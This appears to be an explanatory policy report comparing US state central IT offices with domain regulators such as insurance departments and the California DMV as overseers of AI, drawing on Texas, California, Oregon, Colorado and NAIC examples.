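# Should AI oversight sit with central IT offices or domain-specific regulators?

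## What does AI oversight cover, and who has the power to do it?

AI oversight means setting rules for artificial intelligence systems, checking whether the people who build and use them follow the rules, and acting when they don't. A US state usually has two places to put this work. One is the central IT office, which runs or sets rules for technology across the rest of state government under a chief information officer (CIO). The other is its domain regulators, the agencies that already have legal power over one field each, such as the insurance department, the medical board or the motor vehicle agency. National governments face much the same choice.

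Whether central IT offices or domain-specific regulators should oversee AI depends on what "AI oversight" means, and people use the phrase for three different jobs. It can mean a government's control over its own use of AI, such as the chatbot on a benefits website or the program that picks tax returns for audit. It can mean control over private firms that use AI in an activity the state already regulates, such as lending, insuring or treating patients. Or it can mean control over the development of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which people can use in many fields.

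One agency may well do more than one of these jobs. An insurance department might buy software to spot fraudulent claims and also inspect the software insurers use. It oversees its own AI use in the first case and an industry's in the second. Texas legislators wrote this distinction into law in 2025. State reviewers deciding whether an agency should continue to exist must now assess both how it uses AI in its own operations and how it oversees AI use by the people under its jurisdiction.

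The debate has distinguished between using a model and building one since at least 2023. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a commentary from that year, separated the question of what to regulate from the question of who should do it. Existing law already covers old abuses that AI makes easier or more common, such as scams and hiring discrimination. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." Shortly before the commentary appeared, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a new agency to license any AI effort "above a certain scale of capabilities". His proposal applied to companies that build models and would not change the oversight of banks or hospitals that use them.

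### Where each overseer gets its power

A central IT office often starts from an executive order, a written command from a governor to the executive branch. State constitutional law determines how far such an order reaches, which is usually not very far. The Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *Scope of Governor's Power to Issue Executive Orders*, a memo for state legislators, distinguishes orders that direct the daily work of government from orders that impose requirements on private citizens. A governor can issue the first kind simply as head of the executive branch, but the second kind needs a basis in the constitution or a statute. No court will enforce even the first kind, and an official who ignores such an order risks dismissal, demotion or loss of favor but breaks no law.

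The Washington State Attorney General's *AGO 1991 No. 21* (1991) applied the same reasoning to a governor's order to protect wetlands, after a state senator asked whether the order had the force of law. It concluded that the order did not, but could state a policy and tell agency heads what the governor wanted, on the understanding that the governor could remove those who serve at the governor's pleasure. There are exceptions. Legislatures delegate lawmaking power to governors in emergencies, which is how Washington's governor could close off the area around Mount St. Helens. Courts in Massachusetts and New Hampshire also recognize some inherent power in the office, although a governor there still cannot override a statute.

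A governor's order putting the CIO in charge of AI covers only the state's own AI, and perhaps not all of that, since the governor can't dismiss an elected attorney general. Many offices have a weaker legal basis than an order. Some states now have a chief AI officer, who directs the government's own use of AI. This can be a separate post or an extra duty for someone like the CIO (Anex-Ries and Dwyer, *State Leadership in Public Sector AI Governance*, 2025). Most of these posts were created by a CIO's directive, without an order or a statute, according to the survey in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026).

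An IT statute gives the office firmer legal authority. Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, in force since September 2025, the Department of Information Resources, the state's central IT office, writes a code of ethics for AI and minimum standards for "heightened scrutiny" systems, the Texas version of what other laws call high-risk systems. These systems are meant to make, or to be a controlling factor in, a decision that materially affects someone's access to a government service. State agencies must adopt both the code and the standards, as must local governments, which sit outside the executive branch that a governor commands. The department also compiles an inventory of the AI systems that agencies use.

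The Texas statute applies to private companies as sellers to the state. If the attorney general finds that a vendor has broken the rules, the vendor gets two warnings, each with 30 days to fix the problem, and then the agency that bought the system may void the contract. A vendor that loses more than one contract this way can lose access to all state business. These penalties are a serious threat to a company that depends on government work, but they don't affect one that sells nothing to the state.

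Domain regulators work through licensing. A legislature bars anyone from practicing a trade without permission from one agency, and attaches conditions to that permission. Chapter 4201 of the Texas *Insurance Code* does this for utilization review, the process in which a health insurer, or a company it hires, decides whether a treatment is medically necessary. An outside reviewer needs a certificate from the state insurance commissioner. An insurer that reviews its own claims must follow most of the same rules as a condition of selling insurance. In 2025 the legislature added conditions on AI for health plans issued or renewed from January 2026. A reviewer may not use an automated system to deny care "wholly or partly", and the commissioner may inspect any such system at any time. Automation for fraud detection and office support remains lawful.

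Texas did this by adding another condition for firms the commissioner already regulated, so it needed no new AI office. The method's weakness is that it applies only to licensed firms. A software company is not an insurer, so the commissioner can reach its product mainly through the insurer that uses it.

Cross-sector enforcers, such as state attorneys general and the FTC, complicate the choice between central IT offices and domain-specific regulators because they enforce general law in every field. Their power comes from consumer protection, civil rights and similar statutes, which bind a firm whether or not it holds a license. Some states have added AI provisions to these laws. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, forbids anyone to develop or deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, or to push a person toward self-harm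 or crime. Only the attorney general can enforce it, mostly after the fact. When a consumer complains, the attorney general can demand documents, and the company has 60 days to fix the problem before a lawsuit. Penalties run up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. An agency that licenses the offender can add its own sanctions, including revoking the license, but only after a finding of violation and on the attorney general's recommendation. Attorneys general also advise state agencies on the agencies' own use of AI, as Anex-Ries and Dwyer point out.

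The table compares the three kinds of overseer in a typical state across the three things that AI oversight covers. Much of the detail comes from Texas, and other states differ in minor ways.

| | Central IT office | Domain regulator | Cross-sector enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government's own use of AI** | Binds executive agencies through the governor's order or an IT statute; reaches vendors through contracts | Usually has no power over other agencies; may reach licensed firms that run public programs | Enforces general law against vendors and, where a statute allows, against agencies; also advises agencies |
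| **Private firms' use in regulated activities** | Has no power over a firm that does not sell to the state | Binds license holders through rules, inspections, penalties and loss of the license | Binds firms under consumer and civil rights law, usually after a complaint; some statutes exempt an industry |
| **Building of general-purpose models** | Can set terms only for what the state buys | Has no power over the building; reaches a model once a license holder uses it | Can sue over deception or forbidden purposes, usually once the product is on the market |

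The bottom row is nearly empty. The Texas attorney general, for example, cannot collect a civil penalty over an AI system that nobody has deployed, so that penalty cannot address problems that arise while a model is being built. A few states have passed laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, but neither state IT offices nor insurance departments originally had any authority over them.

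### One model, two buyers

Suppose a vendor in Texas sells the same claims-screening model to a private health insurer and to the state's Medicaid agency, which runs the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The model handles prior authorization, in which an insurer or public program decides whether to cover a treatment before the patient receives it. It compares a doctor's request with clinical criteria, approves the clear cases and sends the rest to a human reviewer with a suggested answer.

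The insurance commissioner has power over the insurer's copy of the software and can inspect it on any day. The insurer cannot let the software deny care. Even its suggested answers are arguably illegal, because a physician who signs a denial that the software proposed may be letting it make the decision "partly". The Department of Information Resources has no authority over any of this.

The Department of Information Resources, not the insurance commissioner, has power over the Medicaid agency's copy of the model. The Insurance Code chapter excludes the state Medicaid program, so the ban on automated denials does not apply and the commissioner has no right to inspect. The agency must list the model in its inventory and follow the code of ethics. Whether it must do more depends on the definition of "heightened scrutiny," which excludes any system that performs a preparatory task for an assessment.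 The vendor could argue that sorting requests for a clinician is such a task. A critic could answer that the same statute treats anything "capable of altering the outcome" as a controlling factor. If the vendor prevails, the duty to assess the model's risks does not apply.

MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), a report from the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid, found no federal rule that explicitly addresses automation in prior authorization decisions. Where a state pays doctors directly, federal regulations do not require a qualified person to review each denial. States that use automation under this arrangement told the commission that their clinicians review denials anyway.

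The two copies are identical, but they may not work equally well for commercial and Medicaid patients. A provider representative warned MACPAC that data from commercial insurance do not reflect Medicaid's more complex patients and services. A model trained on commercial claims could therefore deserve to pass the insurance commissioner's inspection and still make mistakes on Medicaid patients. One office also might not learn what the other has found. The law keeps confidential both what the commissioner learns about a reviewer's criteria and the risk assessments that state agencies prepare, and neither provision requires the office holding the findings to pass them on.

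Choosing the better overseer for this model therefore mostly means comparing offices with power over different things. Even an excellent IT office would not help the insurer's customers, nor would an excellent insurance department help most people whose care the Medicaid agency pays for directly. The harder cases are those where both offices have power or neither does.

Oversight overlaps in Medicaid managed care, in which many states pay private health plans to run Medicaid for them. In Texas, a health maintenance organization (HMO) that does this work falls back under the Insurance Code chapter. Legislators exempted Medicaid plans from some of the chapter's provisions, but not from its ban on automated denials. So the insurance commissioner can inspect the HMO's model, and the Medicaid agency can demand information about it through the contract. But none of the states that MACPAC interviewed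 reported using their existing tools to routinely check health plans' automation, and officials said they might notice it only if denial rates changed sharply.

Oversight may not cover employers' health plans. The Texas chapter does not apply to the "terms or benefits" of plans under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, the federal law on workplace benefits. How much this excludes is debatable, because the chapter's definition of a reviewer includes one who works for an employer. If the vendor's third customer is a large company that pays its own workers' medical bills, the commissioner's authority is at best uncertain, and the IT office has none.

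The Texas Legislature also narrowed the attorney general's role. The ban on intentional discrimination does not apply to insurance services where the company is already subject to insurance law on unfair discrimination. This exemption can extend to a developer whose system an insurer uses, so the same vendor could answer to the attorney general for its Medicaid sale but not for its insurance sale.

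Legislatures can change these boundaries. Texas has given its IT office, the Department of Information Resources, one power over private firms. The department runs a program that lets companies test AI for up to 36 months without the licenses they would otherwise need, if the regulator for the field also approves. In most states, a governor could not have created such a program by order, because it suspends statutory requirements.

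Where there is a real choice about who gets a power, four tests can help decide. Expertise is whether the overseer knows enough about the technology and the field to tell a sound system from a bad one. Consistency is whether similar systems face similar rules, so that an unacceptable claims screener does not become acceptable just because a different customer uses it. Capture is the risk that an overseer comes to serve the firms or agencies it oversees, or some other interest, instead of the public. Blind spots are the uses and harms that an overseer cannot reach or does not notice.

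## How does a central IT office oversee AI?

Central IT offices had power over government software before agencies began buying AI, and most have fitted AI into that work. California publishes its rules and forms, so anyone can follow a tool through its process. Suppose a California department that runs a rent assistance program wants to buy a chatbot to answer residents' questions. The state's central IT office, the California Department of Technology, takes part in almost every step, though it can refuse approval at only some of them and can only advise at the others.

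### The order and the statewide policy

The chatbot's paperwork goes back to Executive Order N-12-23, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2023. According to the State of California's *Executive order* page, the order set out a framework for studying generative AI (software that produces new text, images or other content) and for developing a way to evaluate and use it in state government. Other officials had to work out the details. The Department of Technology released the first version of its risk form in January 2024. In March 2024, about six months after the order, the department's *Technology Letter 24-01* (2024) made every state entity responsible for an inventory of its generative AI and required all new solicitations to include a disclosure clause for vendors.

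Most of the rules are now in California's administrative manual, under *Artificial Intelligence Introduction*. The purchasing rules apply to nearly all of state government, including public universities and the offices of separately elected officials. The rules on inventories, hosting and IT projects apply only to departments under the governor's direct authority, including the rent assistance department.

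Staff must check AI output before using it in a decision, and they may not enter confidential state data into commercially available AI tools. The chatbot must tell residents that AI wrote its messages and let them speak to a person instead. The Department of Technology doesn't need the rent assistance department's agreement to impose these rules.

The office's strongest veto is over hosting. A department under the governor has to run its software in a data center that the Department of Technology has approved. It must also test its first prototype in an approved "sandbox", a closed test environment, using only public data. If the office won't approve a place for the chatbot to run, the project stops, even if the department thinks the chatbot is worthwhile.

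### The proposal form and the risk rating

The rent assistance department has its own CIO, who fills in the first part of the California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025). The form is required for purchases, renewals and systems a department builds itself, and even for free tools if staff enter state data into them. The CIO names the vendor, the model and its version, describes how staff do the work now, and explains which part the chatbot will take over. The CIO also lists the safeguards and any AI features the department will switch off. The department's information security officer then rates the damage a security breach could do, and both officers sign. Since August 2025 the CIO has also had to confirm that the department's labor relations officer received and reviewed the form.

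The rating depends on the possible damage from a breach, the type of data and the type of use, and the highest of the three sets the overall level. Spam filters and grammar checkers rate low. A chatbot that gives the public general information is one of the form's examples of moderate risk. If residents type in their names and incomes, the chatbot processes personal information and its rating rises to high, even if the security officer thinks a breach would do little damage.

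This scale is based more on data security than on how a decision affects the person concerned. Assessing who is eligible for housing or income assistance is listed as an example of moderate risk, and would reach the top level mainly because of the personal data involved. Some ratings also depend on a promise that the department makes on the same form it uses to rate itself. An internal tool that supports decisions without using personal data is low risk if a qualified expert verifies its output against the original source, and moderate risk if nobody does.

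The department, rather than the central office, determines the risk level, according to the State of California's *How to do a risk assessment*. The central office receives the form whatever the rating, and it can audit or question a low one. Otherwise, a department with a low-risk tool can go ahead, largely under existing policies, according to the State of California's *Do risk assessment and prepare procurement package*. Some purchases are exempt from the form, including agreements between state departments with no outside contractor, subscriptions to online news or training, and any other use that the Department of Technology decides is low risk. The Department of Technology has also introduced shorter "EZ" forms for some common uses.

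Letting departments rate the risk of their own AI systems saves the central office a great deal of work, but a department that wants its chatbot quickly has a reason to rate the risk too low. Outsiders would struggle to catch the error because the completed form is confidential. The main check is the central office's right to audit, which depends on someone reading the low-risk forms closely enough to find the ones that understate the risk.

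Our chatbot rates at least moderate, so the CIO also completes the second part, a list of mandatory safeguards. A person must verify the output. The rent program must be able to provide the same service if the chatbot fails, and the vendor may not train its commercial models on the state's data. The CIO must also explain how residents can correct or appeal an error, and state whether the output decides anyone's access to housing, credit or health care, among other things. Under the form, a system must meet every safeguard, but each line has a "not applicable" box and the department ticks the boxes.

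### Consultation and purchase

The manual requires the department to consult the Department of Technology before awarding the contract, but does not require that office's consent. The State of California's *For moderate- and high-risk* guidance describes "consultative services" that help departments meet their program needs. If the terms or scope of the purchase change afterwards, the department must resubmit its documents.

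Central reviewers who believe the chatbot will give applicants wrong answers can therefore object and point to any mandatory safeguard the department hasn't met. If the department has met them all, the reviewers can only advise. They have more control if the chatbot belongs to a formal IT project. The manual requires a department "that is approved to proceed" with such a project to follow the state's project oversight framework as the Department of Technology directs.

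The purchasing check also covers vendors. Under a standard contract clause, a vendor must notify the state in writing if it intends to supply generative AI, or to use it for work that materially affects a state system, the state's risk or the contract's performance. One of the manual's examples is a contractor that drafts a report with AI and has no human review it. If staff unexpectedly find AI in a product, the State of California's *What to do if you unexpectedly discovered GenAI during procurement* requires them to pause the purchase and assess the tool. For moderate-risk and high-risk tools, the department must also make sure vendors document their training data and report incidents.

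Fewer than half of states had comparable contract rules in 2025. *The 2025 State CIO Survey* (2025), by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers (NASCIO), covered 51 state and territory CIOs that summer. It found that 41 percent had adopted procurement terms for generative AI, and the same share required software providers to disclose it. A state without such terms can still write rules for its own staff, but it has less control over the company that makes the tool.

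### The inventory and the review after launch

The department records the chatbot after buying it. Every department under the governor keeps an inventory of its high-risk uses and gives it to the Department of Technology on request, so the central list can be no more accurate than the departments' own risk ratings. In the 2025 survey, 84 percent of CIOs said their states had an inventory for generative AI.

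The department also does most of the work after launch. The staff who wanted the chatbot check from day to day whether its answers to residents are accurate. The department also needs a team from several disciplines to watch for new security, privacy and operational risks for as long as it uses the chatbot. It must report incidents promptly and submit a new form if it turns on AI features that the original didn't mention. The Department of Technology can ask to see the records of older tools during a security audit.

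Oregon's central office has more control at several of these points. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Policy* (Oregon Enterprise Information Services, 2026), which the state CIO issued in June, bars employees from using unapproved AI systems for work. Agencies need the office's written approval before installing a model in the state's data center, and they must build custom AI software in an environment the office has approved.

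An Oregon agency that wanted the same chatbot would follow Oregon Enterprise Information Services' *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Usage Procedure* (2026). It would review the proposal internally, apply the state's risk framework, and file an AI use form with its request for IT investment. The central office reviews the form and, for a higher-risk use, sets additional requirements that the agency must complete. California's central office offers a consultation at the corresponding point.

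Oregon's process is also more open. The CIO oversees a registry of all AI applications that agencies use or are developing, and the office publishes an annual report based on it. For each higher-risk system, the public can read a plain-language account of what the system does, what data it uses, how the agency tested it and who oversees it. After launch, the central office monitors AI across the state for unapproved or high-risk uses and can recommend that the CIO limit them.

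The Oregon policy covers only generative AI and "agentic" AI, which takes actions with little human intervention. It excludes systems that use only data analytics, statistical modeling or machine learning, some of which agencies have used for years. The policy would not cover a conventional model that scored rent assistance applications for fraud, even though a bad score might hurt an applicant more than a bad chatbot answer. California's detailed rules are similarly limited to generative AI. The type of technology matters less under the Texas standards for heightened-scrutiny systems.

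### How much authority state AI officers have

Formal processes like these now exist in most states. NASCIO surveyed the AI officers of 33 states and territories in 2026, and StateScoop reported that 97 percent of the states and territories had AI policies or guidance and 83 percent had a process for agencies to submit proposed uses. At least 46 states had put someone in charge of AI, and 25 had an official with AI in the job title. Fewer than 20 percent of states had a chief AI officer or similar official when NASCIO began counting in 2023.

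The officers' powers haven't grown as quickly as their numbers. In the survey, 72 percent had jurisdiction over all executive branch agencies, but only 44 percent could set statewide AI policies and standards on their own. Another 16 percent shared that power with another body, and the remaining 40 percent or so reported neither. Just over half could enforce the policies. An officer without enforcement power who finds that an agency never filed its risk form can ask for the form, or take the problem to the CIO or the governor.

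Many of the offices also lack money and staff. In the same survey, 56 percent of respondents said that their states had no dedicated AI budget, and 75 percent named insufficient staff as one of their biggest challenges. Since 83 percent had a process for reviewing proposals, at least a third must have had such a process without a dedicated budget. These shortages matter in a system like California's, where the central office has to read self-assessments and decide which to question. A right to audit has little effect if the office has nobody to do the audits.

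The officers' authority may still change, since 76 percent of those surveyed were the first to hold the role in its current form. Illinois named its first chief AI officer in June 2026. State officials had created the post to be the "principal executive and policy authority" for AI, according to GovTech's *Illinois’ First Chief AI Officer Is From the Private Sector* (2026). The share of CIOs with a framework for governing AI rose from 65 percent in 2025 to 78 percent in 2026, according to NASCIO's separate annual CIO surveys.

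NASCIO recommends giving chief AI officers "full authority to establish and enforce enterprise AI standards", where "enterprise" means the whole state government. It argues that this would reduce the burden on agencies and staff and improve cooperation between agencies. NASCIO has an interest in the recommendation because it represents the state CIOs whose offices would gain the authority. The published figures are based on what AI officers say about their own powers. They don't show whether states that give these officers more authority have fewer faulty AI systems, which is the evidence the recommendation would need.

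Still, the problem NASCIO describes is real, because residents get uneven protection when one agency follows a statewide standard and another ignores it. But a state auditor, for example, or a legislature that ties funding to compliance could also strengthen enforcement. Even a CIO with full authority would need enough staff to use it.

### What a governor's order adds and what it lacks

A governor's order has more authority than the CIO directives that created most AI officers' posts, and it can assign work to several departments at once, including ones that don't answer to the CIO. Governors have used this power in different ways.

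| Order | Who does the work | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **California N-12-23** (September 2023) | The Department of Technology and other state agencies | Study generative AI and develop a process for evaluating and using it |
| **California N-5-26** (March 2026) | The Department of Technology with the state's purchasing, personnel and operations agencies | Recommend new certifications for vendors and reforms to the rules for excluding contractors; give staff access to vetted AI tools |
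| **Oregon 26-26** (September 2026) | The state CIO | Develop criteria for outside safety reviews of AI; assess a possible "kill switch" requirement for the most capable models |
| **Utah's order** (October 2026) | The Department of Government Operations, the state's technology and personnel divisions, and individual agencies | Set safeguards against cyberattacks and rogue AI agents; train employees; keep people involved in decisions that affect individual rights |

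Speed is the clearest advantage of central IT oversight. The Oregon order took effect the day Governor Tina Kotek signed it, and she gave the CIO 90 days to propose how to carry it out, according to the governor's office release in Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026). Most deadlines in N-5-26 were 120 days.

A state that issues an order quickly may still take a long time to write a binding rule. An earlier Oregon order, from 2023, created the *State Government Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council*, which delivered its final plan in February 2025. The CIO's binding usage policy came 16 months later. California was faster, perhaps because its Department of Technology could add AI to forms and purchasing rules that agencies already used.

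The limits are easiest to see in California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which uses the state's power as a customer. Governor Newsom asked officials to recommend certifications that would require vendors to attest to and explain their policies against illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations. But officials were asked only to recommend them, and only ones consistent with existing procurement law. The order also does not direct agencies to reopen existing contracts, according to Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), so a chatbot vendor that had already signed would have nothing new to do.

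N-5-26 gives the central IT office a say in which AI companies can sell to California, as well as in how departments use their products. When the federal government designates a company as a supply chain risk, the state's chief information security officer reviews the designation. If the officer thinks it is improper, the state issues guidance so that departments can easily keep buying from that company.

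Kotek's order addresses frontier models through what Oregon buys and uses. It requires the state to assess a "kill switch" requirement but does not impose one. Kotek described the order as a safeguard until the legislature and Congress pass comprehensive standards for AI companies. Newsom signed a further order that September to strengthen AI oversight (Teale, 2026, *Governors take major actions on AI*).

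Utah's order leaves more of the checking to the agencies. According to KSL's *Utah governor signs order for 'pro-human' AI integration into state government* (2026), the state's technology and personnel divisions will work together on AI training for all state employees. Agencies are responsible for human review when an automated process affects someone's rights, and for being open about AI's part in the decision. The agencies know their own programs best, but the order relies on each of them to notice when a person should step in.

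A governor's order is also easy to undo. Oregon's lasts until the governor ends it, and Governor Kotek must reassess the need for it every three months. Her successor could cancel it without the legislature's approval. A governor's order may not reach separately elected officials, and rules based on a statute can leave them out too. The Oregon CIO's usage policy cites the state's IT statute as its authority but doesn't cover the Secretary of State or the State Treasurer.

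Legislatures sometimes turn parts of an order into law. The California Legislature's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024) requires the Department of Technology to update a report that N-12-23 had ordered. It also requires the state's emergency office to study threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure and send the legislature a summary every year. A new governor could rescind N-12-23 without removing those duties. But rescinding it would weaken the basis for the rule on inventories of high-risk uses, because the manual lists N-12-23 as that rule's only authority. The Department of Technology might be able to rebuild the rule on the general IT powers that the manual cites elsewhere.

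A statute can protect an office's authority while leaving its policies open to change. Oregon's usage policy doesn't depend on a governor's order, but a new CIO could rewrite it under the same statute. State CIOs' median tenure was just over two years in NASCIO's 2025 survey, and 12 states changed CIOs during 2024. Texas law leaves less to the CIO. A new CIO there can revise the code of ethics, but only the legislature can repeal the agencies' duty to adopt one.

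## How does a domain regulator oversee AI?

A domain regulator oversees an AI system through its existing power over the firm that uses the system. For example, an insurance department can ask an insurer why an underwriter, the employee who decides whom to insure and at what price, turned down an applicant. It can ask the same question if a model turned the applicant down, without needing an executive order or a new AI law.

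Most domain regulators have some version of the same six tools. The table shows how state insurance departments and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars, apply them to AI.

| Tool | Insurance department | California DMV |
|---|---|---|
| **Licensing** | An insurer needs the department's permission to do business, whether people or models make its decisions | A company needs separate permits to test driverless cars and to put them into service |
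| **Rules** | Bans on unfair discrimination apply to a pricing model as they do to a printed price list | A company must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, then 50,000 without one |
| **Examinations** | Examiners read the insurer's records on its models | Staff review the company's safety case, a structured argument that its cars are safe |
| **Data demands** | Staff can ask for test results, data sources and vendor contracts | Staff can ask for video, software versions and a full account of an incident |
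| **Orders to stop** | The commissioner can order an insurer to end an unlawful practice | The DMV can remove a type of road from a permit, immediately if the hazard is imminent |
| **Fines** | The commissioner can penalize unfair trade practices | Police can send the company a notice of a moving violation, though the rule that created the notice sets no fine |

Licensing gives the other tools much of their force. An insurer that refuses to show examiners its model could lose its license to operate in the state, which is a bigger threat than most fines.

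Insurance departments took their tools from laws that predate modern AI. California, by contrast, had to write special rules for driverless cars, and its DMV first allowed companies to test without a driver in April 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

### The insurance bulletin

States regulate most insurance in the US. Their commissioners work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which drafts model laws and guidance that each state can adopt, change or ignore. In December 2023, the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI, a letter that a commissioner can send to every insurer licensed in the state (NAIC, 2023). It reminds insurers that decisions made or supported by AI must comply with insurance law, including the laws against unfair trade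 practices, unfair handling of claims and unfairly discriminatory rates.

The bulletin "carries no authority" by itself, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails*. Its drafters deliberately left bias and harm undefined and instead used the term "adverse consumer outcomes" for decisions that hurt a consumer in a way that breaks standards the department already enforces. This let commissioners act without going back to their legislatures, but it limits the bulletin to harms that insurance law already forbids.

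Adoption was quick at first. Eight states had adopted the bulletin by late March 2024 (InsureReinsure, 2024), and Delaware brought the total to 22 jurisdictions in February 2025. By April 2025 the total was 24, and four more states had issued related rules or guidance (Mondaq). The states' rules may differ, as the NAIC (2026) cautions on its adoption map that it hasn't determined whether each state's version contains every element of the model.

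A home insurer in Connecticut, which adopted the bulletin in February 2024, might buy software that scores roof condition from aerial photographs and use the scores to set premiums. Under the bulletin, the insurer should have a written program for managing its AI systems from design to retirement. Senior managers should be responsible for the program and answer to the board. The amount of work should match the possible harm to consumers, so the insurer would need to do much more to manage the roof software than software that sorts its mail.

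An examiner could ask to see this program and a list of the insurer's models. For the roof scores, the examiner could also ask where the photographs came from, whether the insurer checked the data for bias, and how it tests for drift, a decline in a model's accuracy as conditions change. Because the insurer bought the software, it should also have records of how it vetted the vendor. Where possible, its contract should let it audit the vendor and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators.

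These terms give the department some indirect power over the vendor, but they depend on the insurer's bargaining power. A national insurer can probably get audit rights from its vendor, while a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

An insurer that ignores the bulletin hasn't clearly broken the law. To punish it, the department would probably have to show that it charged an unlawful rate, mishandled a claim or refused a lawful demand for records. Delaware's commissioner used the state's version to restate the department's power to demand AI records during examinations, according to InsureReinsure (2025). Mondaq reported little sign of significant enforcement in the adopting states in 2025, more than a year after the first of them adopted the bulletin.

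### The examiners' evaluation tool

The bulletin lists the records an insurer should have, but it doesn't give examiners a standard set of questions. An NAIC working group proposed one in the summer of 2025, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Iowa, Louisiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin. The states had volunteered, according to NAIC minutes (2026).

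Foley's *What To Do If You Receive an NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool*, a law firm's guide for insurers, describes four sets of questions, which the tool calls exhibits:

- **Exhibit A** measures how much the insurer uses AI. It covers each area of the business, such as pricing or claims.
- **Exhibit B** covers governance and risk management. The insurer can answer with a narrative or a checklist.
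- **Exhibit C** asks for details of high-risk systems.
- **Exhibit D** asks about the data that the models use.

The NAIC (2026) explained in draft minutes from June that examiners can start with Exhibit A and use the others to look more closely. For the Connecticut insurer, Exhibit A would show that a model affects premiums. If the insurer counts the roof scores as high-risk, Exhibit C would explain how the model works, and Exhibit D would cover the photographs. As with California's risk form for state agencies, a good deal depends on how the insurer classifies its own system. The difference is that an insurance examiner can demand the underlying records in an examination the insurer can't refuse.

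Pilot states have used the questions in general inquiries and in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, according to the NAIC (2026). The financial examinations matter because a bad model can hurt the insurer as well as its customers. For example, a faulty pricing model might lead an insurer to charge too little to pay its claims. Scott Kosnoff, a lawyer quoted in Law Week Colorado's *Regulators probe AI oversight in insurance pilot*, said that regulators mostly want "to get smart about how insurers are using AI".

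The tool is optional, and industry trade groups have criticized it. Iowa's commissioner, Doug Ommen, described it in InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators to pilot an AI evaluation tool for insurer conduct exams* (2025) as one more way to understand what companies are doing and what controls they have. States use their examination powers to keep insurers' answers confidential. Confidentiality makes insurers more willing to be candid, but it also prevents customers and outside researchers from checking whether the examiners asked good questions.

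The pilot was due to end in September 2026. *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (2026), a post by the AI governance software vendor Monitaur, reported that the NAIC had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement and would refine it that fall. The chief executive of another AI vendor wrote in Coverager that the NAIC might consider adopting it in November.

### Colorado's test for unfair discrimination

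An insurer can keep perfect records of a model that discriminates. Colorado has tried to address this by regulating results as well as records. A 2021 state law bars insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit or shopping records, or algorithms and models that draw on such data, in a way that unfairly discriminates by race, sex, disability or several other traits.

Unfair discrimination under this law has three elements. The data or model must correlate with a protected trait, and its use must lead to a disproportionately negative outcome for people with that trait. That outcome must also exceed the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer can therefore defend a gap between groups only as far as real differences in risk or cost explain it.

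Colorado's Division of Insurance adopted a governance rule for life insurers in 2023, which InsureReinsure described as more prescriptive than the NAIC bulletin. The division also published a draft testing rule that year. Life insurers don't usually know an applicant's race, so the draft would have them estimate it from names and addresses. They would then compare approval rates and premiums across groups, allowing for factors such as age and tobacco use.

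A statistically significant gap of at least five percentage points in approval rates would trigger more testing. For example, an insurer that approved 90 percent of white applicants and 83 percent of similar Black applicants would have to look for the outside data responsible for the gap. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and estimates of race from names and addresses are often wrong for individuals. But an examiner could use the test to find discrimination that a review of the insurer's policies would miss.

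Insurance regulators can run this kind of test because they already have a legal concept of fair pricing and staff who know how to compare groups of policyholders. A central IT office could do the same calculations, but it would still have to decide which price differences are fair.

### California's freeway order

A regulator can also stop an AI system that is already in use. In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state.

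The DMV licenses the driving, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company can charge passengers. The CPUC's criteria build on the DMV's permits, as the commission explained when it approved a Waymo filing in August (CPUC, 2026). To get a DMV permit, a company must submit a safety case that covers AI safety, cybersecurity and other topics. The DMV can ask outside experts to help review it. The department must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk", which the regulations don't define, according to Inside Global Tech.

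The California DMV had gained the power to issue the order about six months earlier. In April 2026 it adopted regulations that let it restrict a fleet's size, location or speed, among other things, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Before that, the department could suspend a permit, but a complete suspension would have been an excessive response to a problem on one type of road.

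The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains the text of the regulations, requires 30 days' written notice for most restrictions. The DMV can skip the notice if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, and the department must hold it within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or a department officer or employee the director picks, runs the hearing, so the first review of the decision is internal.

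On November 5, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway driving on November 11, and the order became public on November 17, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

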